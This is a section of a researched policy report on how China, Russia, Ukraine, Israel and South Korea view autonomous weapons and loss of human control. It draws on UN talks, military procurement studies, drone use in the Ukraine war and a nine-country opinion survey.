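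The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the last round of expert talks under the CCW's existing mandate, in August and September 2026, records two Chinese requests. China wanted the definition to cover only weapons designed to kill people and capable of doing so. It also wanted to delete a sentence under which a weapon could still count as autonomous even if a person had programmed it with a set of potential targets. The Chinese delegate feared that this sentence might cover ordinary missiles.

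Like China, the American, Russian and Indian delegations wanted the definition to mention lethality, though they proposed different words. The stress on design mattered more. A definition based on purpose would exclude the Harpy, which its makers built to destroy radars, but one based on capability could plausibly include it, because its warhead can kill the people operating the radar.

The group did not accept China's position. According to a second United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on 4 September that the definition rests on what a weapon can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose. The chair also recorded that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it picks the individual ones itself. The group adopted its report by consensus that day, so any party could have blocked it. At a meeting the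 following week, China welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

China was therefore willing to accept a broader definition than the one it had argued for. It conceded little, since the definition is a working one and binds nobody, but a government that wanted to stall could still have refused. But China abstained in November 2025 when 156 states backed a UN resolution urging faster progress, and it did not join the declaration at a 2026 summit in Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported.

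### What Chinese military writers want and fear

PLA doctrine gives AI a large role. Chinese leaders describe the army's modernisation as moving from mechanisation (machinery) through "informatization" (networks and data) to "intelligentization" (AI and other emerging technologies). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA treats information as the decisive element of modern war. It hopes to gather huge amounts of data and analyse them with AI so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely.

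The PLA has two concepts for putting this into practice. In "system destruction warfare", it would paralyse an enemy by hitting the communications, sensors and command posts that hold the enemy's forces together. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help find the weak points in that system and strike them on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in computer networks. Neither concept requires a weapon to choose its own targets, since a person could approve each strike the software proposed. But a commander who wants to act faster than the enemy will have less time to check the proposals. An enemy with the same idea will also attack China's communications, including the links to its weapons.

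Chinese specialists are well aware of these problems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. The writers were PLA officers and researchers, defence-industry engineers, and academics working on AI and other new technologies. They believed AI gave China a rare chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, though many also thought the PLA was still behind.

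Their worries covered almost every stage of a weapon's life. They doubted that the PLA could collect, manage and analyse enough military data, and they wanted better high-end sensors. They thought its standards and testing were not robust enough. They feared that in a major war it might be unable to protect its networks or keep its communications working. Many worried that AI that was not trustworthy enough could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack friendly forces, and that it might also perform worse in combat.

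These articles are good evidence that some Chinese specialists fear their own country's weapons as well as American ones. They wrote in Chinese for professional journals, so they had less reason than a diplomat to impress foreigners. But not all of their complaints are reasons for human control. A writer who fears that AI will start a war has a reason to keep people in charge of it. A writer who complains about sensors or data wants better equipment, and may be asking for a larger budget. Concern about broken communications can even be an argument for more autonomy.

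The study also has limits as a guide to Chinese policy. In its summary of the findings, CSET reported that "many" experts held a view but gave no proportions, and 59 articles cannot represent all Chinese military writing. Their authors were not necessarily speaking for the PLA. The articles also predate most of the drone fighting in Ukraine and the rapid spread of large language models, which may have changed their authors' minds in either direction.

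There is much less evidence for 2025 and 2026. The most relevant text is a December 2025 glossary entry by the military lawyer Li Qiang. Its demanding definition of loss of control suggests that the concerns of 2020 to 2022 have not disappeared. But Li wrote it for a dialogue with Americans, so it is a less reliable guide than the journal articles to what officers tell each other.

### Does Party control make Beijing warier?

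A common argument is that China's political system should make it especially cautious about autonomous weapons. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not to the state, and political officers share authority with commanders in its units. A leadership so concerned with obedience should dislike a weapon that can act without orders. If such a weapon sank a foreign ship by mistake, the Party would have lost its monopoly on deciding when to use force, and possibly when to go to war.

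Chinese officials rarely discuss military AI without mentioning human control, and Li's definition is strict about departures from what people intended. Both facts fit an explanation based on the Party's role, but neither requires it. Governments without political officers also insist on human control. The specialists in the CSET study worried about data, testing, escalation and friendly fire, which would trouble any competent army, and CSET found that several of the obstacles they described resemble American ones.

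Beijing might, however, think that handing a decision from a captain to a machine tightens its control. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. They add that such systems can centralise command and coordinate several weapons platforms at once, especially autonomous ones. A Party leader who distrusts a junior officer's judgement may prefer software that headquarters has approved, because it has no political opinions and cannot defect.

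This would be a partial view of the risk, because software can run exactly as written and still do something nobody wanted. If every drone runs the same program, they may all make the same mistake at once. But the argument from Party control depends on Chinese leaders recognizing this risk, and the PLA's interest in AI as a remedy for weak officers suggests that many do not.

The argument would be more convincing if Beijing had held back from an autonomous weapon that Washington was willing to field, but no such case is publicly known. At most, Party control may lead China to prefer weapons that stay linked to headquarters over weapons that operate alone. That preference would be hard to maintain in a war if the enemy was jamming those links.

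### What the army has asked companies for

The PLA publishes many of its requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid for work. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a large language model, translated them with a model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

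Many of the PLA's requests were for software to help people understand events and make decisions. One project was meant to predict how certain kinds of events would develop, and others drew on news, social media and business data to forecast unrest and political tension. Many requests concerned finding American ships and submarines or countering American satellites. The PLA also requested deepfakes and systems that recognise people by face or gait.

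A few requests came closer to autonomous weapons. One was for a "collaborative tactical cloud" with fast and reliable communications to support reconnaissance and fire across several domains. Another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The request as described does not specify who would choose the targets, and the aircraft might be scouts or decoys. If they were armed, a person could hardly approve each attack in a fast battle, so in practice the operator might be on the loop at best.

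A third request was for support for "deep reinforcement learning", a method in which software improves by trial and error. This is compatible with China's condemnation of weapons that learn beyond human expectations, because the request refers to simulation models. Engineers can let software learn in a simulator, test the result and then freeze it before any weapon uses it. The fifth characteristic of an unacceptable weapon, by contrast, concerns what the weapon learns from its surroundings after release.

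Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign that they were experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons, but the PLA could still be buying autonomous ones, because the researchers had no access to classified documents and largely set aside requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover later. The requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot readily check the examples. A request shows only that somebody in the PLA wanted a product, not that a company delivered it or that soldiers use it.

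### What is known to be in service

Even less is publicly known about which weapons China has fielded. About three decades ago, it bought the Harpy, a weapon that operates with a person out of the loop. Its warships also carry rapid-fire guns that do much the same job as Phalanx. Neither weapon shows that China is bolder about autonomy than other large military powers, because both attack equipment in fairly narrow conditions.

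The autonomy of newer uncrewed vehicles is harder to judge. The PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but spectators could not see who or what would choose their targets. The request for a system to control 80 aircraft shows that the PLA was interested in operating drones in large numbers, but there appears to be no public confirmation that it has fielded an autonomous swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another.

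The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of restraint in China than in the United States, because China has published no detailed policy that outsiders can compare with its weapons. The United States has published one, and outsiders can also ask its officials which weapons have passed review, though the officials may decline to answer.

### Caution, tactics or different offices?

One explanation for the gap between China's words and its purchases is that the words are a tactic to slow other countries down, but China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons is much better suited to protecting its own freedom to develop them while letting it support a ban in principle. Sun's attack on "absolute military superiority" was plainly convenient for a country that thinks it is behind, and general appeals for human control might encourage opponents of autonomous weapons in democracies, where they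 can put pressure on governments and companies. But a ban on weapons with all five characteristics in the definition would not affect Phalanx, Patriot, the Switchblade 600 or almost anything else the Pentagon is likely to buy.

The difference in tone may also arise because different offices are speaking for themselves. Diplomats deal with foreign governments, engineers have to make the technology work, and PLA units want useful tools within a few months. This probably explains some of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because the defence ministry has made the same public appeal for human control as the foreign ministry. The purchases do not necessarily contradict the appeals, since an officer can want software that coordinates 80 aircraft and also want a person to be able to stop them.

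At least some of the caution is probably sincere, since Chinese specialists expressed it to one another in detail. But there is no evidence that it has held China back, for example by leading the PLA to cancel or delay a weapon it was not sure it could control. The articles in the CSET study suggest why there might be few such cases. They describe AI as a chance to overtake the United States and unreliability as an obstacle to doing so, and the usual response to such an obstacle is to invest more in data, sensors and testing.

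## How do Russia, Ukraine, Israel and South Korea judge the risk?

Russia, Ukraine, Israel and South Korea each judge autonomous weapons with a particular enemy in mind. Most of the recent evidence comes from Russia and Ukraine, because drones in their war increasingly steer themselves for at least part of the flight. Israel and South Korea have used automated weapons for longer, but mostly for narrower tasks such as stopping rockets or watching a border.

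### Russia's case against new rules

Russian diplomats argue that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, and their position has hardly changed in years. In 2021 Russia called existing legal regulation sufficient. The Russian Foreign Ministry has opposed "any artificial prohibitions" on developing or using such weapons, and in November 2026 Russia looked set to resist talks on binding rules, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako reduces the Russian argument to two propositions: a human must answer for the use of lethal force, and each state may decide how that person exercises control.

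Russia defines autonomous weapons narrowly. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it described a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. Ordnance usually means bombs, shells and missiles. If it also includes loitering munitions, many of Russia's attack drones fall outside the definition, however they choose their targets. Russia had already argued that existing highly autonomous systems should not count (Russian Federation, 2018).

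Russia's 2024 submission accepts that people must control these weapons and lists ways to do this. States can limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. They can make the weapons more reliable, test them in realistic conditions, let only trained operators use them, and keep the ability to intervene and switch them off. Much of this resembles what the Pentagon requires. But Russia leaves the choice of methods to each state and says control need not be direct. It would also allow intervention by "a human operator or the upper-level control system", which seems to let one machine supervise another.

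Russia objects more strongly when other countries want to judge its methods. In a June 2026 paper, the Russian Federation (2026) rejected bringing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the international discussion, calling these categories subjective and non-legal. It also listed greater reliability as a way to maintain human control. The two positions are compatible if Russia wants its own engineers, not foreigners, to judge reliability. Russian diplomats also asked who would decide whether a state's use of military AI was "responsible". They suspect that a group of leading countries wants rules that would leave its own members free and hold back "undesirable" states.

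None of these papers defines loss of control. In them, the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible and must understand how the weapon works. A weapon therefore seems to count as controlled if that official set suitable limits before launch, even if nobody can reach it afterwards. The 2024 submission treats the operator as a source of error, including the operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Most accounts of military control, by contrast, treat a soldier's refusal of an unlawful order on moral grounds as a safeguard. In these papers, Russia appears more worried about foreign constraints and human weakness than about the weapons themselves.

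### What Russia has used in Ukraine

Most of Russia's self-guiding drones still attack a target that a person has chosen. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that originally cost about $300. An operator locks it onto a target, and if jamming then breaks the radio link, a simple vision system keeps it on course. The software follows a moving object that stands out from its background but cannot distinguish an armoured vehicle from a bus, so the operator must identify the target correctly before locking on. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the far more expensive Lancet.

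Russia's Lancet drone shows how uneven progress toward autonomous targeting has been. By early 2024 its display had begun to name the kind of vehicle in view, according to SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024), but an earlier version's lock had slipped from a vehicle to a pile of debris. DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone* (2024) described videos where automatic recognition failed and the drone missed or hit something unintended. Two years later, CSIS found that people at a ground station still chose the Lancet's targets, while software refined the final approach. But a preliminary analysis reported in UNITED24 Media's *Russian AI-Controlled Lancet Drone Reportedly Reaches Kyiv’s City Center* suggested that a Lancet that came down near Kyiv's Independence Monument in March 2026 might have been able to find and attack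 targets by itself.

Russia's V2U is a loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that it can search for and select targets with AI. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators could fly early models by hand through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of external communication, so they had no link to jam and operators could not have recalled them.

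CSIS concluded that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If the software made that decision, this was a clear loss of control, at least for anyone who expected the drones to keep to their mission. But V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group.

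The missing modems are better evidence. They mean that no person approved the final attack, though they don't show how the software picked its target. Much of what is known about the V2U comes from Ukrainian examiners, who have an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless, but they could not easily exaggerate a missing modem. Even so, The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* reported at the end of 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission.

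The later V2U meets some of the conditions on Russia's list and fails others. Its battery limits its range and flight time, but its vision software reportedly recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, which is not a narrow set of targets. Without a link, operators cannot carry out "timely intervention and deactivation". A Russian official could still call the drone controlled, because Russia treats the conditions as options to choose from.

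Russia's longer-range weapons are also becoming more autonomous. The "Geran Seeker", a version of the Shahed attack drone, can recognise targets and complete its attack after losing contact with its operator, according to OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine* (2026). Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, cites Ukrainian intelligence on drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their targets. It adds that part of the technology was already in use in the 1980s, when American Tomahawk missiles navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures.

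Russian forces have also harmed civilians with drones they fully controlled. Some of their drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so jamming cannot break the connection and the pilot can abort until the last moment. Mako reports that Russian forces have deliberately hunted civilians with these drones. He also cites a 120 per cent rise in civilian casualties from short-range drones in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured, and argues that AI-assisted drones have worsened compliance with the law. The figures are weak evidence for that claim, because people flew many of the short-range drones by hand.

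### How jamming changed Ukraine's drones

Ukraine turned to self-guiding drones mainly because Russian jamming kept cutting the link between drone and pilot. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both worked increasingly on machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Armies usually place jammers around the most valuable targets, such as command bunkers and artillery, so a pilot tends to lose contact with the drone just before it arrives. Hills and the curve of the Earth can also block the signal.

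The usual remedy is terminal guidance, in which software flies only the last stretch. The New York Times watched a test of Underdog, a small module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other companies' drones. The pilot flies normally until the target comes into view, places a cursor on it, checks an enlarged picture and approves the attack. The software then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the target moves. In the test, the pilot twice took back control just before the drone hit a car. A pilot can do this only while the radio works. In a real attack on a warehouse at Borysivka, a self-guiding drone called the Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down and carried on.

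Terminal guidance therefore prevents loss of control to jamming, but the pilot may lose the chance to change the drone's course. This matters more at longer distances. NORDA's first modules worked from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 its fifth version worked from 2,000. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72. Little will change around an artillery piece in 14 seconds, but an ambulance could pull up beside it in 72.

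CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones might now take one or two. The paper is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Some of the people interviewed sell these drones, and a "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. The figures also do not measure how often drones hit the wrong thing, which matters most for loss of control.

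Production has grown quickly from a low base. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. According to Trench Art, terminal guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range ones in 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres.

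Two other impressive figures are less informative about autonomy. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put the average success rate of interceptor drones, which attack other drones, at 68 per cent, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills*. A mistake there usually does less harm, because the intended target has nobody aboard. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), but CSIS found that people steered the machines remotely in an all-robot attack near Lyptsi in December 2024.

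### What a Ukrainian operator still decides

UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, reports in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages. The article also says that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. CSIS found no legal definition of these weapons either, so soldiers have a rule whose main term is undefined.

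Underdog and the Bumblebee comply if verifying a target just before release counts as the final stage. It is less clear whether the Hornet does. Janes describes its optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, while CEPA's *Ukraine’s Robot Warriors and a Behind-the-Lines Blitz* describes it as locking onto vehicles in the last phase of flight, under intense jamming. If an operator sees and approves the vehicle, a person is in the loop. If the operator only sends the Hornet to a stretch of road where lorries are likely to pass, it is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Public accounts do not show how often each happens.

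Limiting a weapon to certain types of target can replace some of the operator's judgement. The Ukrainian company X-Drone has trained software to find and hit a stationary object, such as an oil-storage tank, with no pilot at the controls. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) cites the defence ministry's account of long-range drone software that takes over from manual guidance on the final approach and looks for military equipment. A category as broad as "military equipment" leaves much more of the identification to the software than an oil tank does, because an oil tank is unlikely to be mistaken for a civilian vehicle.

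Ukraine has tried full autonomy at least once, if the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy is right. He told *New Scientist* that in 2024 ten quadcopters with no video or radio link flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, under orders to attack whatever they found. People later flew other drones over the area and saw that the attack had hit two soldiers and a truck. The choice of area was the only safeguard he described. The account comes from a single industry source, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the mission a one-off test.

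Ukrainians who build and use these weapons mostly discuss errors as performance problems. A captain in the National Guard's Khartia Brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Others told CSIS about sensors that fail in bad weather and software that cannot follow fast or camouflaged targets. These faults all waste drones. Drones that work but hit the wrong person get less public discussion, although NORDA's co-founder, Nazar Bigun, did say, "I think we created the monster".

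Mykhailo Fedorov, first deputy prime minister at the time, said that Ukraine must field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. A government in that position has far more to fear from defeat than from losing control of a drone. Training also puts speed first, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Hawley's findings on undertrained Patriot crews are a reason to worry about such short training. But a drone pilot who picks out a truck on video has an easier task than a Patriot crew reading symbols on a screen, and can often see a mistake.

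Deception may soon matter more than jamming, because an enemy who cannot break a weapon's link can still try to fool its camera. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi discusses why jamming may be losing its effect and what dummy targets achieve.

### Israel's narrow targets

Israel has built some of the world's most autonomous weapons, but most of them target objects rather than people. The Harpy attacks radars. Trophy, which is mounted on tanks, automatically fires at incoming rockets and missiles because the crew would have no time to react. Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, while an operator authorises the interceptors. The main safeguard in each case is the type of target, though Trophy is also limited to defending the space around one vehicle.

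Israeli engineers have also put a person back in the loop. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, has a camera and a radio link that let an operator choose a target and call off the attack. This made the weapon more useful, because the Harpy can only find enemy radars that are switched on, while an operator with a camera can find one that is switched off.

At the CCW talks, Israeli diplomats have opposed a ban, arguing that existing law is adequate and that it is too early to prohibit weapons whose abilities nobody yet knows. They have also argued that such weapons might distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do under fire. They prefer the term "human judgment" to "meaningful human control", and say that people exercise it throughout a weapon's life, including when they design, test and decide to use it. By that reasoning, the Harpy is under control when it dives, because people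 chose what it would attack and where. Loss of control would mean that it attacked something outside those limits.

Israel appears to have published nothing as detailed as the Pentagon's directive, and it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so that treaty's duty to review new weapons does not bind it. Because Israel is within range of its enemies' rockets, it presumably worries more about defences that react too slowly than about an interceptor fired at nothing. A broadly worded ban could also cover Trophy, the system that protects its tanks from incoming rockets and missiles.

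### South Korea's border guns

South Korea has had to consider whether a machine may shoot a person. In 2006 a Samsung company unveiled the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the Demilitarized Zone, the strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. The army began testing it there in 2010. Its cameras detect intruders, and it can demand a password through a loudspeaker before its machine gun opens fire. Some accounts describe a mode in which the gun fires on its own, but the manufacturer denied this and said a soldier must give the order.

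Civilians have no business in most of the demilitarized zone, but a person walking south may be an attacker, a lost soldier or a defector, and North Korean soldiers have crossed the zone to defect. The gun's camera can detect the person but can't reliably tell which of these they are. Officially, South Korea uses the machine to watch the border and leaves the decision to fire to a soldier. This guards against missing an intruder, presumably the greater fear in ordinary times, and against a shot that nobody ordered on one of the world's most heavily armed borders.

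Military customers have asked for the same arrangement. Engineers at DoDAAM, another South Korean company, told the BBC in 2015 that their Super aEgis II gun could originally fire automatically. Customers feared that the gun would make a mistake and wanted safeguards, so the company changed it to require a password from the operator before it would shoot.

South Korea has also been more willing than Russia to write rules. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it among the sponsors of draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles combined prohibitions with other regulatory measures, both based on existing humanitarian law, so they fell well short of banning all autonomous weapons.

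### Does war make armies accept more risk?

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judged the claim that wars other than those between great powers push states to deploy AI they cannot properly control to be plausible but highly conditional. It depends on how much speed and capability an army must give up for safety, and on whether the army values speed and capability more than predictable behavior. The paper is about more advanced AI than the software in today's drones, but the condition applies to drones too, since a commander at war has good reason to want a weapon that works.

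Some of the evidence supports the common claim. Russia kept developing the V2U drone after reports of civilian deaths and removed the modem that would have let someone intervene. Ukraine extended the range of terminal guidance from 400 metres to 2,000, and its leaders want more autonomy at every stage.

But both armies have also chosen to keep the pilot connected. Russia began fielding fibre-optic drones by 2024 and used them to retake most of the territory that Ukraine had seized in Kursk, according to Euromaidan Press. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-guided drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The cable's weight reduces range and explosive power, but these forces accept that in exchange for a drone that a person can steer until it hits. They may do so because skilled pilots hit more often, not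 out of caution. Either way, jamming did not force them to let software control the attack.

Armies at war also stop using equipment that fails. Defence Blog's *Ukrainian troops halt use of AtlasPro recon drones* cites Ukrainian soldiers who said that Latvian drones delivered in 2022 had failed operational tests and remained in storage because of software errors and poor reliability. Those were reconnaissance drones, so the case shows only that a hard-pressed army will still refuse equipment that does not work. A better example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, during which the US Air Force restricted Patriot batteries after they hit friendly aircraft. No comparable case is publicly known in Ukraine, where neither side would be keen to publicise one.

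These cases suggest that war makes armies more tolerant of some risks than of others. Commanders have strong reasons to prevent misses, which waste money, and strikes on friendly troops, which kill people the army cares about. They are under much less pressure to prevent mistakes that harm the enemy's civilians. The V2U can fly tens of kilometres beyond the front, where it is unlikely to meet a Russian soldier. Nearer the front, where friendly troops may be in view, most drones on both sides still attack targets a person has chosen. That may also be because radio links and cables work better over short distances, so a pilot there has less need of a drone that can choose its own targets.

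## What explains the differences between countries?

No single cause explains why governments judge autonomous weapons so differently. Seven explanations come up often: a threatening neighbour, a shortage of soldiers, confidence in the technology, experience of accidents, relations between civilian leaders and the armed forces, public opinion, and whether a country has such weapons. Whether a country has the weapons, or expects to have them soon, best predicts what its government will say in treaty talks. It predicts less well what an army will field in a war, where jamming and the need to hit targets matter more. Most of the other factors help explain why a country buys drones or why its people like AI, but they explain little about how much control its government wants to keep.

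### A dangerous neighbour

Threats from other countries explain only some of the differences, because they can lead a government either to build autonomous weapons or to try to outlaw them. Ukraine and Israel fit the simplest explanation, that threatened countries accept more risk. South Korea fits less well, because it faces North Korea across a heavily armed border yet leaves the decision to fire its sentry guns to a soldier. Pakistan hardly fits at all, because it has fought several wars with India, a much larger neighbour, yet in 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A weaker state that expects its rival to build better autonomous weapons can reasonably conclude that it would be safer if neither side had any.

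The kind of threat a country faces also matters. Jamming explains Ukraine's and Russia's choices better than fear of defeat does. It pushed Ukraine towards terminal guidance, but both armies kept the pilot where a fibre-optic cable solved the same problem. Russia removed the modem from its V2U drone even though it faces far less danger than Ukraine.

### Too few soldiers

A shortage of soldiers is a good reason to buy uncrewed machines but a weaker reason to make them autonomous. A remotely piloted drone keeps its pilot out of danger but still needs a pilot. Autonomy reduces the number of operators needed only when one operator can supervise several machines, which leaves less attention for each.

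A shortage of good officers probably pushes a state towards autonomy more than a shortage of recruits does, because the software then replaces judgement as well as labour. In South Korea, a very low birth rate is shrinking the supply of conscripts. A gun with a camera can do the work of several sentries, so the army can get most of the labour savings while a person still decides whether to fire. China has the world's largest armed forces, but its army sees AI as a remedy for weaknesses among its officers and has asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once.

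### What nine publics think

Public opinion differs only slightly between countries, so it probably doesn't explain much of why their governments disagree. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, conducted between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7.

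The three non-lethal uses were finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and controlling a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. The survey also measured how much good and how much harm people expected from AI in general. The table gives the national averages, all on the same 1 to 7 scale.

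| Country | Support for all six uses | Support for the autonomous lethal system | Perceived benefits of AI | Perceived risks of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.24 | 4.56 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.12 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 5.28 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 4.99 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.25 | 5.43 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 4.55 | 5.30 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.91 |
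| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 4.11 | 5.07 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 4.37 | 5.39 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country. Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. The correction matters for one figure, the British average of 3.89 for the autonomous lethal system. It means the British were the only public to lean against the system, though Germans and Finns leaned only slightly in favour.

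Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for the six uses was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country, so you can infer little about someone's view from whether they are German or Chinese. The modest gaps between countries in the table are also approximate, because people in different countries may not use the scale in the same way.

Governments differ far more than their publics do. In China, the two even seem to disagree. Chinese diplomats insist that weapons stay under human control at all times, while Chinese survey respondents were among the most willing to accept a system that kills without human intervention, though they may have been wary of criticising their army. Public opinion is therefore a poor explanation of the differences between these governments.

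The survey also suggests that a country's optimism about AI is a better guide to its support for military AI than whether it has a dangerous neighbour. China, Taiwan and Spain ranked first, second and third both in how much good they expected from AI and in support for its military uses. Finland and Taiwan both have reason to fear a much larger neighbour, yet Taiwan's average for the autonomous lethal system was 5.06 and Finland's was 4.22. Spain, which has no such neighbour, scored 4.87.

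Optimism mattered most among individuals too. Among people alike in the other respects Jungherr and colleagues measured, each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness (willingness to use military force) went with 0.17 points more. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses together, but it went with lower support for the autonomous lethal system.

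### Why would worried people want more military AI?

Contrary to their prediction, Jungherr and his co-authors found that people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support (b = 0.10, 95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.12). The effect is small, but it also appeared when they looked at the autonomous lethal system alone.

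They suggest that the cause may be a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and provoke a response. A person may fear AI because it is powerful, but fear being left behind even more because they assume other countries will put it in their weapons anyway.

The other explanation is that the risk questions partly measured how important people think AI is. Someone who follows AI closely may expect it to cure diseases and also to destroy jobs. That person would give high scores for both benefit and risk, and might support military AI because it seems too consequential to ignore, without thinking of a rival country. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed each person only once and did not measure how closely people follow AI, so they could not tell the two explanations apart.

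An American poll gives the security-dilemma reading some support. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported on a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Support for building AI-enabled weapons rose to 53 per cent when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, and the share strongly in favour rose from 12 to 25 per cent. A rival clearly changes some people's minds, but the poll does not show that those people were the ones who feared AI.

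Other answers in the nine-country survey fit the security dilemma less well. Support for military AI was 0.10 points higher for each additional point of confidence in the international order, although the security dilemma implies that people who think the world is dangerous and its rules weak should be the most willing to arm. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the effect was only about 0.05 points. The national averages don't fit the security dilemma well either, since China had the lowest perceived risk and the highest support. Nine averages are too few to prove much, but they are a reason not to assume that a finding about individuals also applies to countries.

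The survey's risk scale covered unemployment, losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions, the manipulation of voters, and threats to humanity's existence. None of the questions concerned a weapon that attacks the wrong target, so the survey does not show that people who fear losing control of weapons want more of them. The autonomous lethal system in the survey was also defensive, and people might be less willing to accept a drone that searches for targets. The survey did not include Russia, Ukraine, Israel, or any of the countries discussed below as leading supporters of prohibition.

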